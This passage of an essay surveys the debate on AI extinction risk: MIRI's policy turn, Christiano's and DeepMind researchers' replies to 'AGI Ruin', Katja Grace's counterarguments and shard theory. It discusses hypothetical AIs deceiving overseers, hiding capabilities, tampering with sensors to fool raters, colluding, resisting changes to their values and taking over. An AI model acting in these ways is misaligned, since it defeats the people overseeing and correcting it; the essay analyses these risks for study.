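He also defended being confident about something so hard to predict. Pessimists think survival depends on a long chain of events, any of which might not happen, whereas many people think this of extinction. If survival requires seven independent successes with a 50% chance each, its probability is less than 1%. At 80% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 48%. A long list of difficulties therefore makes doom nearly certain only if each one is severe and overcoming it does little to help with the others. Yudkowsky and Bensinger argued that the difficulties were severe, but said less about how far a single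 advance, such as a reliable way to read an AI's goals, might remove several at once.

### From research to a public campaign

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and this was not its first reversal. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, writes that the organization began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

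Bourgon put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. He said this was because MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken the warnings more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants for their p(doom).

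In "AGI Ruin" in 2022, Yudkowsky mentioned a complete worldwide halt only as the exception to his claim that restraint does nothing but gain time. By 2024 such a halt was MIRI's main objective. Bourgon still thought efforts to achieve it were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, believing that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. One person at MIRI added a dissent to the update, arguing that research was still the organization's greater strength and that solid technical evidence would persuade regulators and laboratories better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

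MIRI kept these priorities. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) described the new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* said that the organization had never tried anything like the book and its publicity, and offered them to donors as a small piece of evidence that MIRI could succeed at work outside its usual field.

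## Researchers who shared the worry but rejected near-certain doom

Most of the people who first answered Yudkowsky's 2022 posts at length agreed that AI could well kill everyone but thought he was too sure of it. In the best-known reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepted much of the danger. In a comment, he put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI at about 20%, with extinction somewhat less likely. That is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty but several times the optimists' few percent.

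### Critics who granted most of the case

The first of these objections came about a week after the April post. Ladish assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log-odds of survival. He objected only to the "dying with dignity" framing, because the phrase calls to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred a habit from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the losses will almost always lose. A good player works out which draws could still win and plays for one of them, knowing that it probably won't come.

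Ladish thought playing to one's outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. He thought the name mattered, partly because a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Commenters objected that card players can usually work out their outs, but nobody knows what could still save humanity. They warned that someone who thinks they have found the only way out may take a desperate step and ruin other ways out they never noticed. Ladish replied that looking for outs might be most of the work. That answers part of the objection, but his version seems to protect less than Yudkowsky's against the clever schemes that worried them both.

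Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who does not work in AI safety, accepted nearly all of "AGI Ruin". In *On AGI Ruin* he condensed the list into ten claims, the last being that humanity was doomed. He fully agreed that a powerful unsafe AGI would quickly kill everyone, that methods for weak systems would fail on strong ones, and that most existing safety work was useless. He also agreed with a claim he thought Yudkowsky had left unsaid, that AI safety efforts had so far done more to advance AI than to make it safe.

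Mowshowitz was least convinced by the deadline, the claim that five rivals would catch up with the leader within two years. He thought the last step to AGI might need an insight or a team skill that rivals lack, since people often overlook for years something they could have worked out at any time. Stolen code would help only thieves competent enough to use it. The deadline mattered because he thought the problem would be very hard but potentially soluble if people did not face both a short time limit and a single attempt. He still expected some time limit, and he called the probability of doom highly unacceptable even if all his doubts were right.

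### What Christiano conceded

Christiano listed nineteen agreements with Yudkowsky before his twenty-seven disagreements, partly to avoid suggesting that everything was fine. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thought dangerous systems might arrive soon, without any event that made experts agree on the danger. He had once given humanity a 50-50 chance of rising to a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID had lowered his confidence.

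He also conceded that training on a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that past some level of ability a very wide range of goals could lead to deceptive alignment. He thought an AI would more reliably learn an accurate picture of its surroundings than a general habit of niceness. In his view, no existing plan for alignment had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision, and many projects described as helping avoided the main difficulties.

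Anyone who read only these nineteen points could mistake Christiano for a pessimist. His disagreements concern what people could do about the danger before it becomes fatal.

### Learning before the critical attempt

Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right the first time they run a system able to overpower them. He said that Yudkowsky often moved from this to the different claim that nobody can learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, and open theoretical questions to work on.

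AI developers lack pressure to use what they learn about alignment. When a bridge collapses, engineers have to change their methods, but a company can sell a valuable AI product without having solved alignment. Christiano concluded that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. The distinction is useful because it separates the risk that researchers could not find out how to align AI from the risk that companies might not wait for them to do so.

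Christiano applied similar reasoning to deception. Yudkowsky had guessed that about half of all alignment problems would first appear in systems that could already hide them. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, whatever other problems were hidden. If they solve it, they can see and study the other problems too. The hidden problems therefore add little to the danger beyond the difficulty of solving deception. This reasoning holds as long as the solution keeps working while systems grow more capable, and Yudkowsky would deny that it does.

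Christiano also rejected the idea of a single leap from safe training to dangerous use. He thought no foreseeable way of building AI required one, since developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers, like breeders, choose what to select for. If people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He expected the breeding to break down eventually, but plausibly only far beyond current human abilities. This makes the evolution analogy less alarming, though still not reassuring. One commenter who agreed with most of the post was unsure what the breeding experiment would produce.

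Another commenter raised the harder problem that a field could learn everything possible from safe experiments and still meet a fatal failure nobody had foreseen. The risk would depend on how long people had to run dangerous systems before automated researchers finished the work on alignment.

### Help from AI systems

Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Well before AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they would contribute in small ways by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. By the time they could double it, they could greatly speed up alignment work too. He admitted that this does not solve the problem, since AIs may fail where humans have failed. But he argued that faster progress would apply to alignment as well as capabilities, so a self-improving AI would not necessarily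 outpace safety work.

This is close to what Ngo had proposed in 2021, and Yudkowsky had already answered that good alignment research requires dangerous kinds of thinking. He had added in "AGI Ruin" that people could not check a powerful AI's proposals. Christiano replied that in nearly every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That is true in general, but alignment may be one of the harder cases, because a proposal can contain an error that appears only when someone runs a system too dangerous to test.

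Christiano also thought AIs could check one another. Yudkowsky had warned that advanced systems might make deals that excluded humans. Christiano answered that such checking need not depend on what the AIs want, because gradient descent can select for systems that raise compelling objections to each other's proposals. A checker that held back objections to its rival's proposals would score badly, and training would change it.

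If AI can help in these ways, nobody needs a single decisive "pivotal act". Christiano thought aligned systems could lower the risk through many contributions, such as improving alignment methods, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using resources that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. He considered the search for a pivotal act unrealistic and politically toxic. A laboratory powerful enough to take away everyone else's computer chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary policy might well fail, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival.

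### A gradual takeoff that could still be fast

Christiano had defended a gradual takeoff in 2021, and he now used that view to criticize the scenarios in "AGI Ruin". He argued that before any AI could build nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones would exist, and these would already have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research. He thought an AI could not easily hide its abilities, since developers constantly train systems to do impressive things and gradient descent would weed out any that held back. He also saw no special threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself", and expected AIs to do research much as people do and get steadily better at it.

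One commenter pressed him on this, pointing out that gradient descent is far from a perfect filter, so concealment might survive if many powerful systems had reason to attempt it. Another expected the danger to come from a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, that learns by reinforcement and makes plans. That commenter thought such systems might become able to destroy the world within a couple of years of becoming prominent, or immediately.

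Although Christiano expected gradual progress, he thought the world would go from large effects of AI to an unrecognizable state in years, and saw a real chance that it would take months. In the comments he put the chance of a "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. One reader who largely shared his views but expected AI much sooner thought that anyone who raised the 2030 figure to 50% should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and a significantly higher p(doom). Gradual progress helps only if people have time to act on what they see, so Christiano's relative hope depended partly on his timeline.

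### Confidence and argument

Christiano's overall verdict was that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions much stronger than his arguments supported. He gave several reasons.

One disagreement was over what it takes to show that a line of research will fail. Yudkowsky often showed that one way of carrying out a proposal, such as using interpretability tools in training, breaks down. But future researchers can choose how to carry it out, so a pessimist needs to argue that no version they could find will work. Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky was suitably open-minded about the tricks a future AI might discover, but much less so about the remedies future humans might discover. This is a strong criticism of the "AGI Ruin" list, which consists mostly of objections to particular schemes, though it doesn't show that a working version exists.

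MIRI had failed to find a formula for corrigibility, but Christiano considered this weak evidence that alignment was hard, because he thought MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Society as a whole had spent very little effort on alignment, so he inferred that nobody yet knew how hard it was, though he accepted that it might be very hard.

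Christiano also asked for predictions. If twenty years of experience had confirmed Yudkowsky's way of thinking, it ought to produce better forecasts than other people's, and Christiano offered to compare. He recalled two predictions that had gone badly. Yudkowsky had bet against the existence of the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two examples picked by a critic are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's general accuracy. The request for forecasts matters more, because most of his distinctive claims concern a period after which nobody could score them.

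Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the previous autumn, agreed with many of these points. He thought that someone who understood consequentialism and evolution well enough to justify such confidence would have found the ideas easier to explain. Another reader objected that experts often have correct intuitions they can't put into words, and that their confidence should depend on whether they are right, not on how well they persuade. Ngo accepted that this happens, but said such intuitions usually need to be backed by successful predictions of some kind.

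The same standard applies to Christiano, who listed his disagreements under the heading "Mostly stated without argument". His claims about gradual progress and checkable research were also forecasts. But because he was defending uncertainty, he needed less support for them than Yudkowsky needed for a probability of doom close to 100%.

### Eight opinions from DeepMind

On 12 August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a survey of her colleagues' views on Yudkowsky's 43 points. The date comes from her index of the team's posts, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). Eight members of the team rated each point from agree to disagree and added anonymous comments. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind, and eight volunteers from one team cannot represent the field. The survey is still valuable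 because their job was to prevent what Yudkowsky predicted, and they worked at one of the companies he expected to cause it.

| Reaction | Claims in "AGI Ruin" |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | AI will not stop at human level; a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training on a goal does not instil that goal; accepting correction conflicts with consequentialist reasoning |
| Most disagreement | A pivotal act is necessary; researchers confuse two incompatible approaches to alignment; nobody can teach others to notice lethal problems; surviving worlds would already have a plan |
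| Most divided | The world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI; no weak system can save it; capabilities generalize further than alignment; intelligence has a simple core and alignment has none |

The team mostly accepted the ways alignment could fail. Its members disagreed about the claim behind Soares's sharp left turn, that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

Respondents often agreed with a statement but doubted how much it added to the risk, and Krakovna wrote that scoring the two separately would have been better. One person mostly agreed that training against a detector teaches a system to evade it, but said Yudkowsky treated deception as certain when honesty was also possible. Several agreed that discovering an AI's murderous plans would not show anyone how to build a safe one. One nevertheless thought the discovery would massively change the debate in companies and governments,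 whereas Yudkowsky's April post had imagined managers carrying on regardless.

Others besides Christiano objected to a pivotal act. One respondent thought it more likely that a tiny group would want to build a dangerously ambitious AGI and most of the world would prefer that it did not. This reversed Yudkowsky's picture, in which a tiny group has to save the world from everyone else. Others thought cooperation among Western laboratories might be enough to buy time, though such cooperation was still hypothetical. Another respondent agreed that halting AGI worldwide would be very hard.

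About a year later, Krakovna felt somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation. She also thought that the language models of the time were surprisingly unlike the relentless goal-pursuers Yudkowsky feared, and that their skill at deception lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment research, though she cautioned that this could change. Rohin Shah, now head of AGI safety at Google DeepMind, has since stated the middle position more bluntly. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI ends up with catastrophically different goals by default, but that the arguments made it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention.

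### Gaps in the chain

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) examines the basic argument for doom, which is older and simpler than "AGI Ruin" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It divides the argument into three claims: superhuman AI will be goal-directed, its goals will be bad, and it will be able to overpower humanity. The essay is dated 31 August. AI Impacts (2022), the research project that hosts it, posted it on its blog in October with the description "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk". Grace called these weaknesses gaps, not refutations, and thought some of them could probably be filled.

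The three claims form a chain, so their probabilities multiply, as they do in Bensinger's steps to survival. If each claim is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 51%. At 95% each, it is 86%. To reach 99% overall, each claim must be about 99.7% likely. In *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reader considered all three claims likely and agreed that rejecting any one of them would change their overall assessment.

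### How goal-directed AI will be

Grace began with a precise kind of goal-directedness, that of a utility maximizer, which ranks every outcome and always takes the action it expects to lead to the best one. Instrumental convergence applies fully to such a system. If one maximizer wanted everything to be red and another wanted everything to be a cube, they could agree on red cubes but would still fight if there was too little energy for both projects.

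No real system can do the calculations that perfect maximizing requires, so Grace imagined a range of systems. At one end is a thermostat, further along is a system that also opens the windows, and at the far end is one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She thought many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end, like a household robot that runs on a huge set of reflexes and never looks for a strange new way to tidy. Customers might prefer such systems, since one that pursues a slightly wrong goal without limit would cause trouble long before it destroyed the world. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

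Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design of the system. An AI can drive a car across town without inventing anything. But an AI that reliably achieves something all of humanity cannot must, almost by definition, find new ways to do it, and they expected most of those ways to include gathering resources or manipulating people. People will keep setting harder tasks, partly because they compete. Once one political party uses an AI to place its election advertisements, the other needs an AI that can win against it.

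This reply deals well with the reflex robot, but its claim about "most" routes has the same weakness as Bensinger's comparison with randomly chosen plans, because training does not pick routes at random. Jenner and Treutlein suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether trial and error keeps working until AIs can take over alignment research. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about this.

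### How close an AI's values must be

Even if AI systems do pursue goals, Grace doubted that a small error in those goals would be fatal. Human values vary from person to person, and a future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than one run by another person. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that value is "fragile" because leaving out one part, such as boredom, could make the ideal future a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks nothing like a face, yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People who write down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned those values from a lot of data would make smaller mistakes.

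She made an exception for deceptive alignment, since the real goals of a deceptive system could be almost anything.

Jenner and Treutlein distinguished two kinds of small error. Let U(s) be how good an outcome s really is and U′(s) the AI's estimate. If the two never differ by more than ε, then the outcome s′ that the AI likes best is nearly as good as the truly best outcome s*:

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

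If errors are at most ε everywhere, the loss is at most 2ε, so Grace is right about that case. The pair worried about errors that are tiny in ordinary cases and enormous in a few. If an AI tampered with every camera and sensor so that all seemed well, human raters would give that outcome a high score, and a system searching for high scores would tend to find it. Similarly, a generator that imitates photographs makes good faces, but a search for the image that a face detector scores highest ends with something that is not a face.

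The reply is convincing for a system that searches hard for the highest score, but much less so for one that imitates. This second gap therefore depends partly on the first, because the less strongly a system maximizes, the less its errors in unusual cases matter. Grace also pointed out that an AI that cares only about the near future has little reason to take over the world. Jenner and Treutlein answered that a goal spanning a few years is long enough to motivate a takeover if the takeover takes less than a year.

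### What intelligence alone confers

Grace's last group of gaps concerns power. She compared a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in modern America. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge and institutions that many people built up over a long time. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. By her reasoning, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society.

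Such an AI might also lack money, legal rights and trust, and the income from its work would go to its owners. She noted that people of IQ 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She argued that taking over the world would take an absurd amount of effort and resources for most goals, and that the standard argument leaves out the factual question of whether AI would make it easy enough.

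She conceded that AIs would probably absorb human knowledge and coordinate better than people do, which may leave them in a stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests. This gap therefore affects how fast a takeover could happen more than whether one could. Accordingly, Jenner and Treutlein argued that people would keep building stronger systems until some could win, without defending the claim that the first slightly superhuman AI would.

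A commenter replied that the level needed for a takeover would rise too, as people learned to control AI and used some systems to restrain others. A modern soldier is far more powerful than an ancient one but still cannot conquer a country alone, because staging a coup requires soldiers to trust each other. One of the pair conceded that their response had not addressed this well. They still feared that AIs would collude, or that humans would own the whole economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from it.

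Grace's final objection was that the argument would also apply to corporations. They too pursue goals that differ from human welfare, seek power and can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to end humanity. Jenner and Treutlein answered that a corporation consists of a limited number of poorly coordinated humans and cannot grow in ability as AI can. Grace had anticipated such an answer and said that the original argument should then state those differences and rely on them. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

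## Shard theory and how training might form an AI's values

By the summer of 2022, much of the argument about doom depended on how training shapes a neural network's goals. Bensinger's comparison with randomly chosen plans assumes that training shapes them weakly, while Grace's comparison with image generators assumes that it shapes them well. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, tried to work out how the goals would form, and called their account *shard theory*.

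Pessimists treated human beings as a case of training gone wrong, because natural selection did not make people want genetic fitness. Pope and Turner also started from humans, but asked how a person comes to care about things while growing up. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with how people learn within a lifetime.

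### What a reward does

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act to maximize a numerical reward signal. Many people in AI safety inferred that a very capable system trained this way would want the signal itself and would eventually seize whatever produced it, a failure called *wireheading*. Turner believed something similar throughout his doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, but in July 2022 he argued against this view in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

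He defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The formula for one of the simplest training methods he considered shows why he doubted that training would usually produce one. A network in situation s takes action a with probability π(a|s) and receives a reward R, and the training program then changes the parameters:

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

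The gradient term gives the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the reward R sets how far to move. Suppose a toy cleaning robot's only parameters are its scores for two actions. It has a 20% chance of picking up trash, and the step size is 0.5. If it picks up the trash and gets a reward of 1, the chance rises to about 36%. A reward of 2 would raise it to about 55%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 20%. The reward changes the robot's habits, but nothing in the formula makes the robot want R. Turner compared reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the network's thinking.

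The effect of a reward depends on what the system was doing when the reward came. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, and a process called *credit assignment* strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened instead, and they could drift toward caring about reward for its own sake. Turner thought this possible but unlikely to dominate. He admitted that most people, offered either the pleasure of pizza without the pizza or the pizza without the pleasure, would probably take the pleasure.

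In Turner's AI example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the can. Training strengthens the robot's skill at spotting trash and its tendency to put trash away. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. Turner argued that if the robot cares about trash, it will not press the button, because it will see that doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the trash on the floor.

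Turner answered the obvious objection, that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. He also used the pessimists' example of evolution and genetic fitness.

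That example supports the pessimists as much as it supports Turner. If training an AI on reward does not make it want reward, it may not make it want what the designers meant by the reward either, as Yudkowsky had already said. Turner's essay weakens the case for one kind of disaster, in which the AI wants its reward and takes over to secure it, but the AI could still come to want something that merely happened to accompany the reward in training. Pope pointed out, in a comment that Turner included as a footnote, that even the trash robot would probably want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

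Readers also questioned how widely the argument applies. Ngo, who had made a similar point in earlier work, thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. Lawrence Chan, who later condensed shard theory into nine theses for the forum, thought that as training broadened, fewer things would happen to coincide with reward. A robot that only collects trash can confuse reward with tidiness, but if a system is rewarded for mazes, sonnets and software, its tasks have little in common except the reward. Turner had conceded in the essay that broad training might strengthen thinking about reward, and that he had not analysed systems that begin as language models. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to one family of training methods, in which the system does not plan with an explicit model of its surroundings.

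### A child and a juice pouch

Pope and Turner set out the larger theory in September 2022, in "The shard theory of human values". They assumed that the cortex, where most learning happens, starts out with roughly random fine wiring, that it builds a model of the world by learning to predict what it will sense next, and that simple circuits fixed by the genes, such as one that detects sugar, supply rewards.

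A baby tastes juice, and the sugar circuit releases a reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever the baby just did, perhaps closing a hand around a pouch in front of it. The next time a pouch appears in the same place, the baby is more likely to grab it. At this stage the baby has learned little more than a reflex triggered by the sight of a pouch.

Meanwhile the baby's model of the world improves, and the baby learns that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Turning around to look for the pouch now leads to juice, so reward strengthens that too. Later the child can work out where an adult might have put the pouch and go there. By then the influence has become a group of habits and thoughts directed at juice as an object in the child's model of the world, not at the taste signal or the reward. Pope and Turner called such an influence a *shard* and defined a person's values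 as these influences on decisions, each active in contexts like those that formed it.

The same process forms shards for toys and for adult company. The theory describes each active shard as "bidding" for the plans that satisfy it. A juice-shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind, because recalling it led to juice in the past. Competition between two shards of similar strength would explain why a baby keeps turning from an interesting adult to the bottle and back, which would look irrational if the baby had only one goal. Social values would form the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke, until something like valuing the friendship has formed.

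Some shards also learn to protect themselves. A person who wants to be healthy may avoid the sweets aisle so that the desire for sweets never becomes active. Without reinforcement, that desire weakens. According to the forum's *Shard Theory* page, shards in a large network could become intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain weakness of will and why people's values change when they reflect on them.

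The authors had a further reason to think that people learn most of their values. Genes cannot easily make someone fear death directly, because each brain learns its own idea of death and stores it in a slightly different place. The genes therefore have no fixed location to attach the fear to. But they can attach a reward to the taste of sugar, because the tongue's wiring is predictable.

### From children to AI systems

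Udell's *Shard Theory*, an early overview by a member of Turner's research group, applied the theory to artificial systems as well as people, since both learn by reinforcement. The theory made its authors more hopeful because fairly crude rewards, acting on a system that learns about the world, had produced people who care about friends, children, dogs and fairness, without anyone writing down a perfect definition of human values. They inferred, roughly, that developers who reward an AI for helping people should expect it to pick up several values, some close to what the developers intended. Once the AI is capable enough to protect its values, it will protect those too.

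According to "AGI Ruin," designers must give a system one particular goal when training could equally well give it another. Under shard theory, they need concern for people to be one of the system's several strong values by the time it can defend itself. Turner told researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize, because he thought training would not produce a system that maximized it. He wanted them to study which rewards, in which order, produce which values.

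Turner later illustrated this with a plan for training an AI to care about diamonds, in which the AI first acquires the concept of a diamond and then gets rewards in situations that strengthen a diamond-shard. Soares replied that the plan would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds, and that training general intelligence requires much besides diamonds, which would shape the system's values too. He thought niceness and the other shards the theory's supporters hoped for were unnatural things for training to produce.

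Another objection, from a forum reader, was that people behave well partly because others of similar strength can punish them, and a superhuman AI would have no equals. The authors replied that other people's reactions matter only through the reinforcement they cause in a person's brain, and that developers can reinforce an AI directly. The reader was not satisfied, arguing that a software developer who gets into trouble for mentioning a security hole may learn to keep quiet about the next one, and that an AI trained on human approval might learn to do the same.

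Turner agreed that such pressure exists. But he argued that people are the only known source of human-compatible values, and that they got those values through something like training on rewards. In his view, anyone who thinks the method cannot work for AI therefore has to name a relevant difference between AI and people. He said he had become much less worried about the difficulty of alignment after comparing how people actually turn out with the failures that alignment arguments would predict in them.

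The demand is fair, but critics can meet it. The most obvious difference is that developers do not know what the human reward circuits are, and shard theory depends heavily on those circuits being simple enough to imitate.

Pope and Turner did not claim that an AI will be safe by default. Bad rewards can produce bad shards, and some people end up cruel. Turner also wrote that nobody could rule out systems that strongly value reward, but that such systems were not inevitable. The two men shared a theory but estimated the risk differently. Pope came to put it at a few percent, and he argued for that estimate at length in 2023.

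### How much is built in

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, had already described the brain as two systems. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes them as a "learning subsystem", which starts out somewhat like an untrained neural network and learns during the animal's life, and a "steering subsystem", which guides it. Shard theory draws so heavily on this picture that one forum user called it mostly an attractive name for Byrnes's ideas. Turner acknowledged drawing on Byrnes but said that shard theory puts more emphasis on how competing influences interact.

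Byrnes mostly agreed that people learn their particular desires. Nobody, he pointed out, has separate genes for liking one brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani. But he objected to Pope and Turner calling the inborn reward circuits "crude". He guessed that describing these circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. High-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else but do not acquire the same concern for others, which suggested to him that inborn rewards strongly influence what people come to care about. He said nobody knows what those rewards are. Until someone specified the rewards for an AI, he would withhold judgement on whether that AI would turn out friendly, though he considered himself less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

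This seems to be the most serious objection to reasoning from people to AI. If concern for others depends on a complex set of inborn rewards, then rewarding an AI for pleasing its raters may leave out the rewards that produce it.

Another critic, arguing from behaviour genetics, pointed out that many human values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. He expected heritability to fall with age if genes only set up the reward circuits and experience did the rest. Turner replied that the reward circuits keep acting throughout life. Byrnes added that a person with an inborn leaning toward, say, authoritarian ideas may not encounter those ideas until adulthood, so the leaning shows more strongly later. These replies are plausible, and they show that a trait can be heritable without being hard-wired. They also make the theory harder to refute, because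 it is then compatible with heritability that rises or falls.

Two findings from animal research count more strongly against shard theory. Hormones in pregnancy lead a first-time mother to groom and care for her young immediately. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. A version of the theory in which reinforcement builds every value cannot easily explain either finding, because the animal wants something before reward could have taught it to. Turner conceded that these cases counted against the theory.

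*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience more generally. It finds that the theory fits well with conditioning, the kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a metronome or a rat press a lever for food. But people also learn by imitating others and taking on ideas they have heard, and they deliberately direct their attention toward long-term plans. Someone on a diet may reach for a juice box, remember the diet, and take water instead. Pope and Turner could call the diet another shard, but the objection is that people do not usually acquire such plans through their own rewards.

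### Whether the shards survive reflection

The optimistic conclusion depends on several values lasting as a system becomes more intelligent, and shard theory itself gives a reason to doubt that they will. Shards that plan ahead can steer the system away from situations that activate competing shards. The competing shards then get less reinforcement, and the shards that plan ahead gain influence.

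In a toy version, each shard has a score, and the system follows a shard with probability proportional to e raised to that score. If two shards have equal scores, the system follows each half the time. If one is reinforced until its score is three points higher, the system follows it about 95% of the time. With enough further reinforcement, the system behaves as if it had one goal, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares had expected of advanced AI.

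One reader imagined editing his own mind and thought he would keep a few goals, such as having a positive impact or becoming extremely good at a skill, and remove his taste for good food and his vengefulness. This worried him because the goals he would keep were the ones that felt most like maximizing something. Another reader complained that shard theory's supporters were so keen to rebut the idea of a single-minded maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how a coherent agent emerges from a collection of shards.

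Turner answered that he expected the shards of a reflective system to bargain and settle on one overall goal, which would give weight to each shard the system endorsed. Such a bargain could preserve some concern for people even in a system that acts coherently, but only if that concern still had influence when the bargaining began. Neither Turner nor Pope had a way to estimate how much influence it would have.

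Turner later said that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt that some of the critics who told him everyone already knew this material did not seem to understand it. He had also come to think that further theory was less important until he had confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

### What would count as a test

Chan admired the theory's ambition but noted that it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Without those, almost any behaviour can be explained by positing a shard. Pope and Turner had tried to answer this objection in advance with an invented claim that sunflowers make people timid. They wrote that the theory rules this out because no history of rewards would have produced such a shard. A reader then suggested a possible history, in which sunflowers remind someone of quiet places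 away from work and school. When another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner said that the best way to refute the theory was to refute its assumptions about the brain. He accepted that the theory does not rule out wide ranges of values, and observed that people do have a wide range.

Applied to AI, the theory depends on training having predictable effects, which Chan doubted. He cited a tiny network trained on one kind of arithmetic, which learned different internal solutions when researchers changed only its random starting point. If the values of a large system varied as much, a developer could not choose them by choosing the rewards.

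The experiments that came closest to testing shard theory used a maze-solving network. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with reinforcement learning to reach cheese that was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When they placed the cheese elsewhere in other mazes, the network still navigated competently, but it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

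In 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked inside this network and found eleven channels, groups of internal numbers laid out like a map of the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single number in one channel could draw the network toward a square without cheese. The researchers also recorded the difference in the network's internal activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted that difference during a run, the network largely ignored the cheese. Their control over the network was only partial, and some routes were much harder to redirect than others.

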